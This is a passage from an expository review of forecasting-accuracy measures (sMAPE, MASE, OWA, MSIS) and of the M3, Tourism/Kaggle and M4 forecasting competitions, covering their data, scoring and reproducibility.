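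The choice of $m$ can change the score a lot. If the museum's numbers typically change by 16 thousand from one month to the next, $m = 1$ halves the MASE of Naive2 to 0.23, with no change in the forecasts. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) notes that work on MAPA, another forecasting method, always uses $m = 1$, so its MASE figures for seasonal series are not comparable with the usual ones.

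One advantage of MASE is that it divides by the same number for every method, whatever the forecast, so a forecast 10 too high counts the same as one 10 too low. Another is that adding a constant to the data does not change the score. If the museum opened a second site with exactly 200 thousand visitors every month, and forecasters knew this, the errors and the MASE would stay the same, but Naive2's sMAPE for January would fall from 6.5% to 1.5%.

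The usual statistical tests of whether two methods are equally accurate require the differences between their scores to have a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, showed that MASE fits these tests, while various other measures do not.

### What a naive forecast should score

An average score over thousands of series is hard to interpret if equally good forecasts get very different scores on different series. Castle and colleagues checked whether this happens by calculating what a naive one-period-ahead forecast should score on three kinds of data.

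If a series varies randomly around a fixed level, with independent values of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a forecast that repeats the last value has an error equal to the difference between two consecutive values. This difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and its average size is $1.13\sigma$ for normally distributed data. Dividing by the level gives an expected sMAPE of about $113\,\sigma/\mu$. The expected MASE is about 1, because the new error and the past errors have the same average size.

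If a series starts at zero and rises by about the same amount every period, its level after $T$ periods is about $T$ times the typical rise, while the error of the naive forecast is still about one rise. The expected sMAPE is therefore about $100/T$, which shrinks as the series gets longer, but MASE is again about 1.

**Changes of a constant average percentage.** Finally, let the series grow by an average factor $g$ each period, such as 1.05 for 5% growth. The latest change is proportional to the current level, so the length of the series cancels out of sMAPE. It does not cancel out of MASE, because the denominator includes the much smaller changes from the early years:

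$\text{sMAPE} \approx 200\,\frac{g - 1}{g + 1} \qquad\qquad \text{MASE} \approx \frac{g^T}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g^{t-1}}$

With growth of 5%, the expected sMAPE is 4.9% for a series of any length. The expected MASE is 1.6 after 20 periods, 2.3 after 40 and 5.0 after 100. These formulas ignore random variation in the growth rate, so they work best when growth is steady.

Suppose a dataset contains one series of each kind, all with 50 past changes, and that the standard deviation of the first series is a fifth of its mean. The naive forecast should score as follows:

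| Series | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Varies around a fixed level | 22.6 | 1.0 |
| Rises by a constant amount | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Grows by 5% each period | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The first series contributes about three quarters of the total sMAPE, and the third contributes nearly 60% of the total MASE. Each series counts once in both averages, but series with higher scores affect the average more. A method that forecasts noisy, stable series well will therefore tend to do well on sMAPE, and one that forecasts growth well will tend to do well on MASE.

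Real yearly data look most like the third kind. Castle and colleagues found that naive forecasts on the yearly series of M3 and M4 have a one-step MASE well above 1, as expected for growing series. Their simulation with average growth of about 2.5% and a standard deviation of 10% gave a MASE of 1.4.

Longer horizons raise the yearly scores further. MASE divides errors up to six years ahead by the average one-year change, so even a good method can score well above 1. In the 2023 study of Bayesian smoothing models, the standard Theta method has a MASE of 2.77 on M3's yearly series and 0.86 on the monthly ones. The yearly series make up 21% of the collection but, if every series counts equally, account for 28% of Theta's total sMAPE and 42% of its total MASE.

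### Where MASE breaks down

MASE has its own problem with small denominators. Take a yearly series that stays at 50 for 39 years and then moves to 51. The average past change is 1/39, so a forecast that is wrong by 1 gets a MASE of 39, although the error is only about 2% of the level. One series like this can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. If the history is constant, MASE is infinite. Castle and colleagues set it to zero in that case, which gives every method a perfect score.

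MASE's dependence on training length is probably a bigger problem for comparisons between datasets. Castle and colleagues built 10,000 artificial series to resemble M4's yearly data and forecast six periods ahead. With 28 training observations, Theta had an sMAPE of 16.6 and a MASE of 4.0. They then generated series with 250 observations but applied Theta to only the last 40. The sMAPE hardly changed, at 17.1, but the MASE rose to 23.3. Most of that increase comes from the older observations, which Theta did not use and which affected only the denominator.

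Averaging ratios can also make the benchmark look better than it is. If a method halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse, although the gain and the loss are equal in proportion. The geometric mean is 1. MASE uses the arithmetic mean, so it is biased towards the naive forecast in this way.

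### Scoring M3 again

Hyndman's recalculation covers the leading M3 entries and the main commercial programs:

| Method | Recalculated sMAPE | Published sMAPE | MASE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 13.01 | 1.39 | 17.42 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 13.19 | 1.47 | 18.00 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 13.49 | 1.42 | 17.35 |
| Box-Jenkins automatic | 13.72 | 14.01 | 1.54 | 19.13 |
| Autobox 2 | 13.82 | 14.41 | 1.51 | 18.23 |
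| Autobox 1 | 15.20 | 15.23 | 1.69 | 20.36 |
| Autobox 3 | 15.46 | 15.33 | 1.57 | 19.31 |

Theta ranks first on sMAPE and MASE, but ForecastX narrowly beats it on MAPE. ForecastPro beats ForecastX on sMAPE but loses to it on MAPE and MASE. Box-Jenkins automatic beats the second Autobox entry only on sMAPE. Cerqueira et al. (2025) note in *ModelRadar* that there is no consensus on the best measure, but that most measures agree on the best model if the sample is large enough. In M3, the three measures roughly agree on first place but not on the places below it.

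Hyndman wrote that he could not reproduce the published sMAPE with any definition and did not know how the organisers had calculated it. Most of the difference between his figures and the published ones seems to come from the averaging, not the formula. His code averages the errors within each series and then across the 3,003 series, so each series has the same weight. The published totals weight each forecast equally.

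The published scores by frequency make it possible to check this. Weighting Theta's four scores by the number of forecasts gives 13.01, exactly the published total. Weighting them by the number of series gives 12.73, close to Hyndman's 12.76. For Box-Jenkins automatic, the same two weightings give 14.01 and 13.73, and Hyndman's figure is 13.72. For ForecastPro, the calculation leaves a difference of 0.06, so something else must account for a small part of the gap.

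Some later papers give each series equal weight, and others give each forecast equal weight. Fiorucci and colleagues report an overall sMAPE of 13.05 for the standard Theta method, whereas the study of Bayesian smoothing models reports 12.79. Their scores for each frequency are almost the same, so the difference comes mainly from the weights. The effect is larger with MASE because yearly scores are much higher than monthly ones. Theta's MASE in the later study is 1.42 with equal weight for each series and would be about 1.15 with equal weight for each forecast. A new method can appear to beat Theta simply because its score is averaged per series while Theta's is copied from the 2000 paper.

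Attempts to reproduce the first M competition ran into a similar ambiguity. In *Reproduction of Forecasting Methods in the M Competitions*, Boylan, Babai and colleagues (2016) had two teams program the simple methods independently, one in MATLAB and the other in Visual Basic. For the naive forecast, the median percentage error within the training data was 5.9% when they pooled all observations, but 5.4% when they first took the median for each series. Only the 5.9% matched the published figure.

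The 1982 paper also lacked information the teams needed. An earlier researcher had to write to Makridakis to learn that the seasonal adjustment in Naive2 included an extra preparatory step. Even with such details settled, some scores differed. The published MAPE for simple exponential smoothing 12 periods ahead was 17.5%, and the reproduction gave 16.6%. That gap is larger than the differences between many of the methods in M3.

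### The case for keeping sMAPE

Researchers mostly keep sMAPE so that they can compare new results with old ones. According to the study of Bayesian smoothing models, sMAPE has well-documented problems but may still be the fairest way to compare a new method with the original M3 entries, since the entrants would have optimised their methods for it. This is plausible, though the organisers used five measures and it isn't certain which one each entrant optimised for.

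Hyndman sees little point in sMAPE except for this kind of comparison, and he argues that the stored forecasts make it unnecessary even there. That is true for the 1998 entries, but not for later methods published with only an sMAPE score.

Forecasters are still debating sMAPE. In 2025 *Foresight*, a journal for practising forecasters, published a special feature on it that included Hyndman's history of the measure and a new variant by Slawek Smyl for series with many zeros. Stephan Kolassa responded by calling for simulations of how any error measure behaves in different situations. In *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* (2026), he went further and described sMAPE as "either unnecessary or dangerous". When the actual value is zero, any nonzero forecast scores 200%, so if zeros are common enough, the best strategy is to forecast zero every time.

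These last objections matter little for M3 and M4, where every value is positive, but sMAPE still favours high forecasts and gives noisy series a large weight. Reporting it together with MASE is a reasonable compromise, because it shows when a ranking depends on the measure. The study of Bayesian smoothing models gives an example. Its new models, which allow a more flexible trend, beat the original Theta entry on both measures over all of M3, with an sMAPE of 12.29 against 12.76 and a MASE of 1.30 against 1.39. On the monthly series, however, the new model has a slightly worse sMAPE than MAPA, 13.77 against 13.62, and a slightly better MASE, 0.83 against 0.84.

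## The Tourism competition, 2010 to 2011

The first competition to use MASE covered only tourism. The name "Tourism competition" refers to two projects on the same series. In the earlier one, a study published as *The tourism forecasting competition* (2011), Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues ran all the methods themselves. The later one was an open contest in 2010 on Kaggle, a data science competition website, where anyone could try to beat the study's forecasts.

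Later users often confuse the study with the Kaggle contest. Godahewa and colleagues, for example, trace the data to the contest, although the study's working paper dates from December 2008. The study compares standard methods run by one team, while the leading contest scores are the best of many attempts by people who could see how well they were doing.

### The series

National tourism bodies, including those of Australia, Hong Kong and New Zealand, supplied some of the series. Academics who had used tourism data in earlier research supplied the rest. The training lengths in the table are the full series lengths given in *N-BEATS* minus the forecast horizons.

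| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest | Average | Longest | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 518 | 4 | 7 | 20 | 43 | 23% |
| Quarterly | 427 | 8 | 22 | 92 | 122 | 39% |
| Monthly | 366 | 24 | 67 | 274 | 309 | 51% |

The range for the monthly series matches the one in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019). The monthly series are on average nearly three times as long as M3's, but the yearly series are slightly shorter than M3's. The working paper by Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2008) lists 380 monthly, 427 quarterly and 530 yearly series. The published collection has 26 fewer series, so averages from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

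The last column uses a classification of product demand patterns that Syntetos, Boylan and Croston devised in 2005. In this classification, a series is erratic if its values vary a lot relative to their mean, and intermittent if it often drops to zero. Over the whole collection, 36% of the series are erratic, far more than in M3 or M4. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) describes this 36% as "erratic or intermittent", but none of the series can be intermittent because every value is positive.

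A series counts as erratic if its squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean, is above a cut-off, usually 0.49. An erratic series can still be easy to predict. Suppose a ski resort has 100 thousand visitors in each of three winter months and 10 thousand in each of the other nine, every year. Its squared coefficient of variation is 1.44, so it counts as erratic, but the seasonal naive forecast would predict it perfectly. Strong seasonality and decades of growth probably explain why the share of erratic series is highest among the monthly ones.

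### What the study tested

Athanasopoulos and colleagues compared two families of methods. Pure time series methods, such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, use only the past values of the series. The other family adds explanatory variables, such as economic growth in visitors' home countries. Some of these models are regressions that relate arrivals to present and past values of these variables. A time-varying parameter model also lets the strength of each relationship change over time. A vector autoregression forecasts arrivals and the explanatory variables together, each from the past values of all of them.

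The study also examined temporal aggregation, the adding up of monthly figures into quarterly or yearly ones. A tourism office that needs a yearly total can forecast it directly, or forecast each of the twelve months and add up the results. Converting the data to yearly totals first removes the seasonality and averages out some of the noise, but it reduces 23 years of monthly data to 23 values.

The competition also evaluated prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the actual value with a stated probability. The 366 monthly series have 8,784 test values in total, so 95% intervals should contain about 8,345 of them. If they contain far fewer, the intervals are generally too narrow. On the seasonal data, three fully automatic time series algorithms gave accurate point forecasts, and two of them also had coverage close to the stated rates. Coverage is only a partial test,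 since a method can reach 95% by making some intervals far too wide and others too narrow.

### Why explanatory variables did not help

The pure time series methods were more accurate than the models with explanatory variables, even though incomes and prices affect travel.

A forecaster who uses explanatory variables has to predict those variables as well. Suppose arrivals rise by 2% for every 1% rise in incomes in the visitors' home country. A forecaster who expects incomes to grow by 3%, when they grow by 1%, will overestimate arrivals by about 4%, even with a perfect model of the relationship.

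A vector autoregression produces its own forecasts of the explanatory variables but needs many parameters. With four variables and two past years of each, every equation has nine coefficients, counting the constant. The average yearly series has 20 training values, and the first two lack a full history. That leaves 18 values for estimating nine coefficients, which will mostly fit noise.

The explanatory variables may also add little new information. If incomes have grown steadily for twenty years, the trend in arrivals already reflects that growth, and a method that extends the trend gets most of the benefit without income data. This argument fails when conditions change suddenly. In the second international tourism forecasting competition, a separate contest in 2023, 24 teams forecast Chinese outbound travel after the pandemic. Song, Li and Wu (2026) report in *A review of the second tourism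 forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* that explanatory indicators improved accuracy in that contest. Outside information is plausibly more useful when borders were closed for much of the recent period a series covers.

Chatfield's old complaint that such comparisons test the analyst as well as the method also applies to the 2011 study. But its authors had no obvious reason to neglect the models that lost. Song, for example, has published work on time-varying parameter models for tourist arrivals.

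### Why the naive forecast did well on yearly data

The study's other main finding was that naive forecasts are hard to beat on yearly data. The table gives the MAPE of the study's time series methods. *N-BEATS* lists these scores by frequency and averages them, weighting each forecast equally. The last column averages the same scores but weights each series equally.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | All, by forecast | All, by series |
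|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (seasonal for quarterly and monthly) | 23.61 | 16.46 | 22.56 | 21.25 | 20.99 |
| Theta | 23.45 | 16.15 | 22.11 | 20.88 | 20.70 |
| ForecastPro | 26.36 | 15.72 | 19.91 | 19.84 | 21.09 |
| Exponential smoothing, automatic choice | 27.68 | 16.05 | 21.15 | 20.88 | 22.07 |
| ARIMA | 28.03 | 16.23 | 21.13 | 20.96 | 22.26 |
| Damped smoothing | 28.15 | 15.56 | 23.47 | 22.26 | 22.74 |

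On yearly series, only Theta beat the naive forecast, and by less than 1%. On monthly series, ForecastPro beat the naive forecast by 12%. The winner therefore depends on how the results are averaged. ForecastPro comes first if every forecast counts equally, but falls behind both Theta and the naive forecast if every series counts equally, because yearly series make up 40% of the collection but only 15% of the forecasts.

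A high share of irregular series can't explain the yearly result, although *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* gives that explanation. The yearly series are the least erratic of the three groups, and ForecastPro had its biggest advantage on the monthly series, which are the most erratic.

A better explanation starts with the seasonal naive forecast for monthly data, which ignores the latest eleven months. Other methods can use those months to see whether tourism is growing. On yearly data, the naive forecast repeats the latest value, so other methods have less to gain.

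The quarterly data support this. *Tourism competition data*, a blog post by the creator of a software package for these series, compares several methods and finds the seasonal naive forecast particularly effective four and eight quarters ahead, where it too repeats the newest value. Theta had the lowest MASE in this comparison for horizons of four quarters or more, and the average of ARIMA and exponential smoothing did better than either alone.

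The trend is the main pattern that forecasting methods can use in yearly data, but the series are short. With 20 values, or as few as seven, a method can easily project a few good years forward as lasting growth. Theta limits the resulting error by projecting only half the fitted slope.

MAPE's bias towards low forecasts also helps the naive forecast when growth is uncertain. Suppose arrivals have grown by 8% a year to 100 thousand. Four years ahead, a method that extends the trend predicts 136 thousand, while the naive forecast is still 100 thousand. If growth continues, the naive forecast is wrong by 26%. If growth stops immediately, the trend forecast is wrong by 36%, although both errors are 36 thousand visitors. The naive forecast's lead of 4 or more points over most other methods may therefore overstate how much more accurate it was.

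### The Kaggle contest

The first of the contest's two parts covered the 518 yearly series and ended in September 2010. According to KDnuggets' *Kaggle competitions* (2010), 21 teams beat the best method in the study. The second part, on the quarterly and monthly series, opened the same month. The overall winner was to receive 500 Australian dollars and an invitation to describe the method in the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

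Lee Baker, an embedded systems engineer from New Mexico, won part one, and Phil Brierley, who competed as SaliMali, won part two. Baker and Jeremy Howard won the contest overall as a team, with the lowest MASE on the yearly series and the second lowest in part two (Baker and Howard, 2011, *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series*).

Baker and Howard's method was a weighted combination of three simple forecasts: the naive forecast, a straight-line trend, and a trend fitted with more weight on recent years.

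1. The naive forecast for next year is 132.
2. The ordinary line of best fit rises by 8 a year and reaches 136.8.
3. If each year counts half as much as the one after it, the line of best fit is steeper, because growth has been faster recently. It rises by 9.6 a year and reaches 140.7.
4. With equal weights, for simplicity, the combined forecast is 136.5.

The combination predicts growth of 4.5 thousand, about half the 8.7 thousand the steeper line implies. Including the naive forecast dampens the trend, much as Theta does. That may be why the method worked on yearly data, where most of the study's trend methods failed.

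Brierley also used a weighted combination of statistical methods. Both winning entries used the older idea of averaging forecasts, although KDnuggets described the typical Kaggle user at the time as someone trained in computer science who preferred neural networks.

The contest ranked teams by MASE, but the scores below are MAPEs reported in *N-BEATS*. The first row gives the lowest score among the six time series methods in the study.

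| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time series method in the study | 23.45 (Theta) | 15.56 (damped) | 19.91 (ForecastPro) |
| Baker and Howard | 22.73 | 15.14 | 20.19 |
| Brierley (SaliMali) | – | 14.83 | 19.64 |
| Stratometrics | 23.15 | 15.14 | 20.37 |
| Robert | – | 14.96 | 20.28 |
| Idalgo | – | 15.07 | 20.55 |

The gains were modest. Baker and Howard's error on yearly series was 3% lower than Theta's. Brierley's error was 5% lower than that of the best study method on quarterly series, but only 1% lower on monthly series, where the other four teams did worse than ForecastPro. The teams might look better on the contest's own measure, for which they presumably tuned their forecasts. The first row also has an advantage, because it uses a different method for each frequency, chosen after the results were known.

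### Does a leaderboard improve forecasts?

In earlier competitions, entrants submitted forecasts and learned their scores only after the competition ended. Kaggle showed scores on a public leaderboard and let teams revise and resubmit their forecasts. In *The value of feedback in forecasting competitions*, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2011) challenge the traditional design and conclude that feedback "significantly improves forecasting accuracy".

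There is a good argument for allowing feedback, because a working forecaster sees new data every month and can drop a method that keeps failing. A competition with a single submission may therefore understate what skilled people can achieve. Feedback also exposes simple mistakes, such as a program that puts the seasonality back in the wrong month.

However, the contest's better scores could have causes other than feedback. It attracted many teams, and the best of many will usually beat a single research group even without feedback. The teams also had the study's results to beat. The cleanest way to measure the effect of feedback would be to randomly choose which teams see their scores, then compare the two groups' final forecasts.

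The leaderboard also creates a risk of overfitting, in which a team adapts its forecasts to chance features of the test data. If a team submits 20 equally good versions of a method, and their scores differ only by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, the version with the best score will on average look about 0.19 points better than it is. That is a small difference, but Brierley's lead over ForecastPro on the monthly series was only 0.27 points.

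A team can also use the leaderboard to learn about the test period. If it raises all its forecasts by 2% and its score improves, tourism probably grew faster in that period than the team had assumed. Real forecasters can't get this information until the period is over.

Organisers can reduce the first problem by showing scores for only part of the test data and ranking the teams on the rest. This works less well against the second, because tourism series from the same years rise and fall together to some extent, so scores on some series also give information about the others. To rule out both problems, organisers would have to ask for forecasts of a period that hasn't happened yet and allow feedback only on earlier periods.

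### What is public today

Anyone can now download the 1,311 series with their test values. Peter Ellis packaged them for the programming language R as Tcomp, which he describes in *Data from the 2010 Tourism Forecasting Competition* (Ellis, 2018). Researchers at Monash University published the monthly series separately as the *Tourism Monthly Dataset* (2020).

The explanatory variables are not public because of the conditions under which they were supplied. *Tourism competition data* points out that outsiders therefore cannot explore one of the study's most important findings, that these variables did not help. Outsiders can rerun the time series methods but can't check whether a better model would have made use of the economic data.

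The time series results are only partly reproducible. When Ellis recalculated them, the MAPE of the naive forecasts matched the published figures exactly. The scores for ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta differed, which he attributes to software changes since 2011. All his MASE values were slightly higher than the published ones, and he could not explain why.

The naive forecast's MAPE matches, so the data and the forecast errors must be the same, and the difference in MASE probably comes from the denominator that divides those errors. The original calculation may have included the test data in that denominator. The standard definition uses only the training data, but *N-BEATS* gives a formula that includes both.

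Suppose a yearly series has 20 training values and changed by an average of 5,000 visitors a year in the training part, then by 8,000 a year over the four test years. Including the test part raises the denominator from 5,000 to about 5,500 and lowers a MASE of 2.0 to about 1.8. This would explain why the published values are lower than Ellis's, but the explanation is a guess. Until someone finds the cause, researchers who report MASE on Tourism should rerun the older methods with their own code, because comparing against the 2011 figures would put their method at a slight disadvantage.

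## The M4 competition of 2018: data and scoring rules

By 2017, researchers had been testing new methods on M3 for 17 years, and anyone could look up its test values. In his blog post *M4 Forecasting Competition* that November, Hyndman called the data "done to death". He also noted that the *International Journal of Forecasting* rarely publishes a new method unless it can compete with the original M3 entries, which gives authors a reason to keep adjusting a method until it scores well on M3. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) acknowledge in *The M4 competition* that methods now tend to overfit M3 and that some researchers choose settings to suit the known test values.

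M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018 with €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) says the aims were to include more series and methods and to evaluate prediction intervals. Entrants could not see the test values during the competition, but the organisers released them on 4 July 2018, and since then anyone has been able to tune a method to M4 too.

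### Hyndman's objections

Hyndman wrote his post before the rules were final. He liked the size of the collection, but thought a new competition should try new types of data or new forecasting tasks instead of repeating M3 on a larger scale. Makridakis replied the next day on Hyndman's blog, and the official rules followed in December.

| What Hyndman wanted | Makridakis's reply | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
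| Daily and hourly series | Already planned, but not yet on the website | 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly series |
| Full forecast distributions, or intervals at several levels | Would exclude over 95% of methods | A 95% interval for each forecast, optional, with a prize |
| Code, not just a program file that runs | Would put off people who hoped to use their method commercially | Most entrants had to post their code |
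| A leaderboard and repeated submissions | Too complex, and unfair to part-time entrants | One set of forecasts, as in earlier M competitions |

In *M4 Forecasting Competition update*, Hyndman thanked Makridakis for taking account of his concerns and said he thought the competition was much improved. Those concerns probably influenced the code rule more than the extra frequencies, which Makridakis said he had already planned. Hyndman did not accept the argument about distributions. Makridakis had counted exponential smoothing among the methods that cannot produce intervals, but Hyndman pointed out that it can, through its underlying statistical model.

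The code rule made M4 much easier to check than M3. Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) report in *The M4 competition*, the closing paper of the journal's special issue, that the organisers fully replicated almost half of the submitted methods, including the top nine. The M4 Competition's *M4 methods* repository stores the forecasts from all 49 valid entries, ten benchmarks and two standards of comparison, so researchers can rescore even the entries whose code was kept private. The *M4* data object (2019) in the R package Mcomp2018 holds the series and the 25 most accurate sets of forecasts.

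### How the organisers chose the series

On 28 December 2017, four days before the competition started, the organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. The series cover economics, finance, demographics and industry, with some from areas such as tourism, trade, real estate and transport. The table below gives the lengths of the training part of the series. The shortest and longest lengths come from Castle and colleagues, and each average is the average full length minus the forecast horizon.

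| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 31 | 835 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 92 | 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 216 | 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 1,022 | 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 2,357 | 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 854 | 960 |

M4 uses the same horizons as M3 for yearly, quarterly and monthly series, but its average quarterly or monthly series is more than twice as long. The longest yearly series has 835 training values, so it would start in the Middle Ages if it ended recently. Very old observations are of doubtful use for forecasting, and Castle and colleagues limited all but the daily and hourly series to 40 years.

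The organisers must have fixed the number of series for each frequency and then drawn at random within each, because a purely random draw would not produce exactly 23,000 yearly series, or exactly 5,000 weekly, daily and hourly series combined. They may have done something similar for subjects, since the monthly data include 10,017 industry series and 10,016 macroeconomic ones.

| Subject | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly, daily and hourly | Total |
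|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 6,538 | 6,020 | 10,975 | 1,588 | 25,121 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 5,305 | 10,987 | 1,723 | 24,534 |
| Macro | 3,903 | 5,315 | 10,016 | 168 | 19,402 |
| Industry | 3,716 | 4,637 | 10,017 | 428 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 1,858 | 5,728 | 34 | 8,708 |
| Other | 1,236 | 865 | 277 | 1,059 | 3,437 |

M4 is larger than M3 and has a different mix of subjects. Finance makes up 25% of the series in M4, compared with 10% in M3. Demographic series are prominent in M3's yearly data but make up only 5% of M4's yearly data.

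### What the data are like

Most M4 series are very persistent, meaning that changes in level tend to last. Castle and colleagues measured this by regressing the logarithm of each value on the logarithm of the previous value. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the last value does not help predict the next one, and a coefficient of 1 would mean that a 10% jump is still there in full one period later. The estimates cluster near 1 at every frequency. Repeating the last value is therefore a fairly good forecast on M4, especially for daily data, where few methods improve on it.

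Every value in M4 is positive, as in M3 and Tourism. The series are also fairly smooth. About 10% are erratic, from 2% of the daily series to 18% of the yearly ones, compared with 36% of the Tourism series under the same classification.

The organisers concealed what each series measures and when it starts, so entrants knew only its frequency and broad subject. This stopped them from looking up the test values, but also from using knowledge of the product, country or period. For daily data, they did not know whether a week had five observations or seven. The start dates became public after the competition. Castle and colleagues regard the concealment as a limitation because it rules out judgement and any method that forecasts one variable from another.

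### OWA, the measure that decided the ranking

M4 scored point forecasts with both sMAPE and MASE, and needed a single number for the ranking. The two measures are on different scales, so a plain average would mostly reflect sMAPE. The overall weighted average, or OWA, first divides each by the score of Naive2:

$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}}{\overline{\text{sMAPE}}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\overline{\text{MASE}}}{\overline{\text{MASE}}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$

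The bars denote averages over all series. Naive2 has an OWA of exactly 1, as *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes, and lower values are better. *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) describes an OWA of 0.89 as "about 11% more accurate than Naive2".

The division comes last, and this matters. Here is an example with two series and invented numbers:

| Invented series | sMAPE, new method | sMAPE, Naive2 | MASE, new method | MASE, Naive2 |
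|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Noisy | 15 | 20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Average | 8.5 | 10.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The ratio is 8.5 / 10.5 = 0.81 for sMAPE and 1 for MASE, so the OWA is 0.905. The new method seems about 10% better than Naive2, even though its errors are twice as large on the steady series.

*Optimizing accuracy and diversity* (2023) also uses a version introduced by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which calculates an OWA for each series separately. The new method then gets 2 on the steady series and 0.75 on the noisy one, for an average of 1.375, which makes it look much worse than Naive2. The official order avoids the enormous ratios that occur when Naive2 is almost perfect on a single series, but it gives series with large errors most of the influence.

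For the same reason, averaging the OWAs for each frequency doesn't give the overall OWA. The winning entry scored 0.778 on yearly series, 0.847 on quarterly, 0.836 on monthly and 0.920 on the rest. Weighted by the number of series, these average 0.830, but the official figure is 0.821. The yearly series, where the winner did best, have large errors, so they count for more than their share of the series.

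### Which series decide the score

M4 averages the errors within each series first, so every series has equal weight, whereas the published M3 totals give equal weight to every forecast. Monthly series have 48% of the weight in M4 and yearly series 23%. Under M3's rule, those shares would be 68% and 11%.

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the collection, so they largely determine the overall score. The weekly, daily and hourly series make up the other 5%, and their share of the overall sMAPE is even smaller because their percentage errors are small. The winner's sMAPE was 4.0 on these series and 11.4 overall, so they accounted for less than 2% of its total. Halving the winner's error on all 5,000 of them would have improved its overall sMAPE by 0.9%, slightly less than a 2% improvement on the monthly series would have. The competition included the daily and hourly data that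 Hyndman had wanted, but a team trying to win had little reason to spend time on them.

MASE gives the daily series somewhat more weight because of the seasonal period, $m$, that M4 uses in the denominator. M4 sets $m$ to 12 for monthly data, 4 for quarterly, 24 for hourly and 1 for everything else. With $m = 1$, the denominator for a daily series is the average absolute change from one day to the next, while the forecasts extend 14 days ahead.

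If a series is a pure random walk, in which every change is independent of the ones before, the typical error of a naive forecast grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over 14 days the error averages 2.6 times the typical daily change, so the expected MASE is 2.6. For a monthly series, the error over 18 months averages 2.9 times the typical monthly change. But the denominator of the MASE is then a typical twelve-month change, which is $\sqrt{12}$, or about 3.5, times as large as a monthly one, so the expected MASE is 0.85.

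If every M4 series behaved like this, the daily series would account for about 9% of the total MASE, more than twice their share of the collection. The yearly series would account for 35%, as much as the monthly series, even though there are more than twice as many monthly series. Real yearly series often have a trend, which raises their share of the total MASE further.

The organisers set $m$ to 1 for both weekly and daily data, where one might expect 52 for weekly data and 5 or 7 for daily data. Castle and colleagues used 52 for their own weekly forecasts and learned the organisers' value only after the competition. They found no seasonality in the daily data, so a value of 1 does little harm there. It matters more for weekly series with a yearly cycle. Naive2 makes no seasonal adjustment when the period is 1, so on these series it is the same as the plain naive forecast, and a method that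 models the cycle can beat it more easily.

On monthly and quarterly data, by contrast, Naive2 adjusts too many series for seasonality. It adjusts a series only if a test detects seasonality, and Castle and colleagues showed that the test detects it too often. The test checks for correlation between values one full cycle apart, which a persistent series has even without a seasonal pattern. They found fewer seasonal series when they applied the test to growth rates instead. Unnecessary adjustment adds noise to the forecasts, which probably makes Naive2 a little easier to beat on these data too.

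### MSIS, the measure for prediction intervals

M4 was the first M competition to score prediction intervals. Entrants could submit a lower limit $l_t$ and an upper limit $u_t$ for every forecast, and aimed to include the actual value 95% of the time. Of the 49 valid entries, 20 did so. The organisers ranked them by the mean scaled interval score:

$\text{MSIS} = \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+H}\left[(u_t - l_t) + 40\max(l_t - y_t,\,0) + 40\max(y_t - u_t,\,0)\right]$

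Here $d$ is the denominator of MASE. Each forecast's score is the width of the interval plus 40 times the distance by which the actual value falls outside it.

For the museum, $d$ was 8 thousand visitors. Suppose a forecaster gives these intervals, in thousands:

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 50 to 70 | 58 to 73 | 85 to 110 |
| Actual visitors | 64 | 75 | 100 |
| Width | 20 | 15 | 25 |
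| Penalty | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The total is 140, the average is 46.7 and the MSIS is 5.8. If February's upper limit had been 75 instead of 73, the interval would have been 2 wider, but there would have been no penalty of 80, and the MSIS would have been 2.6.

The penalty factor of 40 comes from the 95% target. Raising the upper limit by one unit always adds 1 to the score for width, and subtracts 40 whenever the actual value is higher still. These effects cancel on average when the chance of a higher value is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The same holds for the lower limit, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by giving the 95% interval they believe leaves a 2.5% chance on each side. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

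Simple coverage, which the Tourism study used, lacks this property. The M4 organisers published each entry's coverage error (the gap between its actual coverage and 95%) but did not rank entries by it.

### Seeing another series' future

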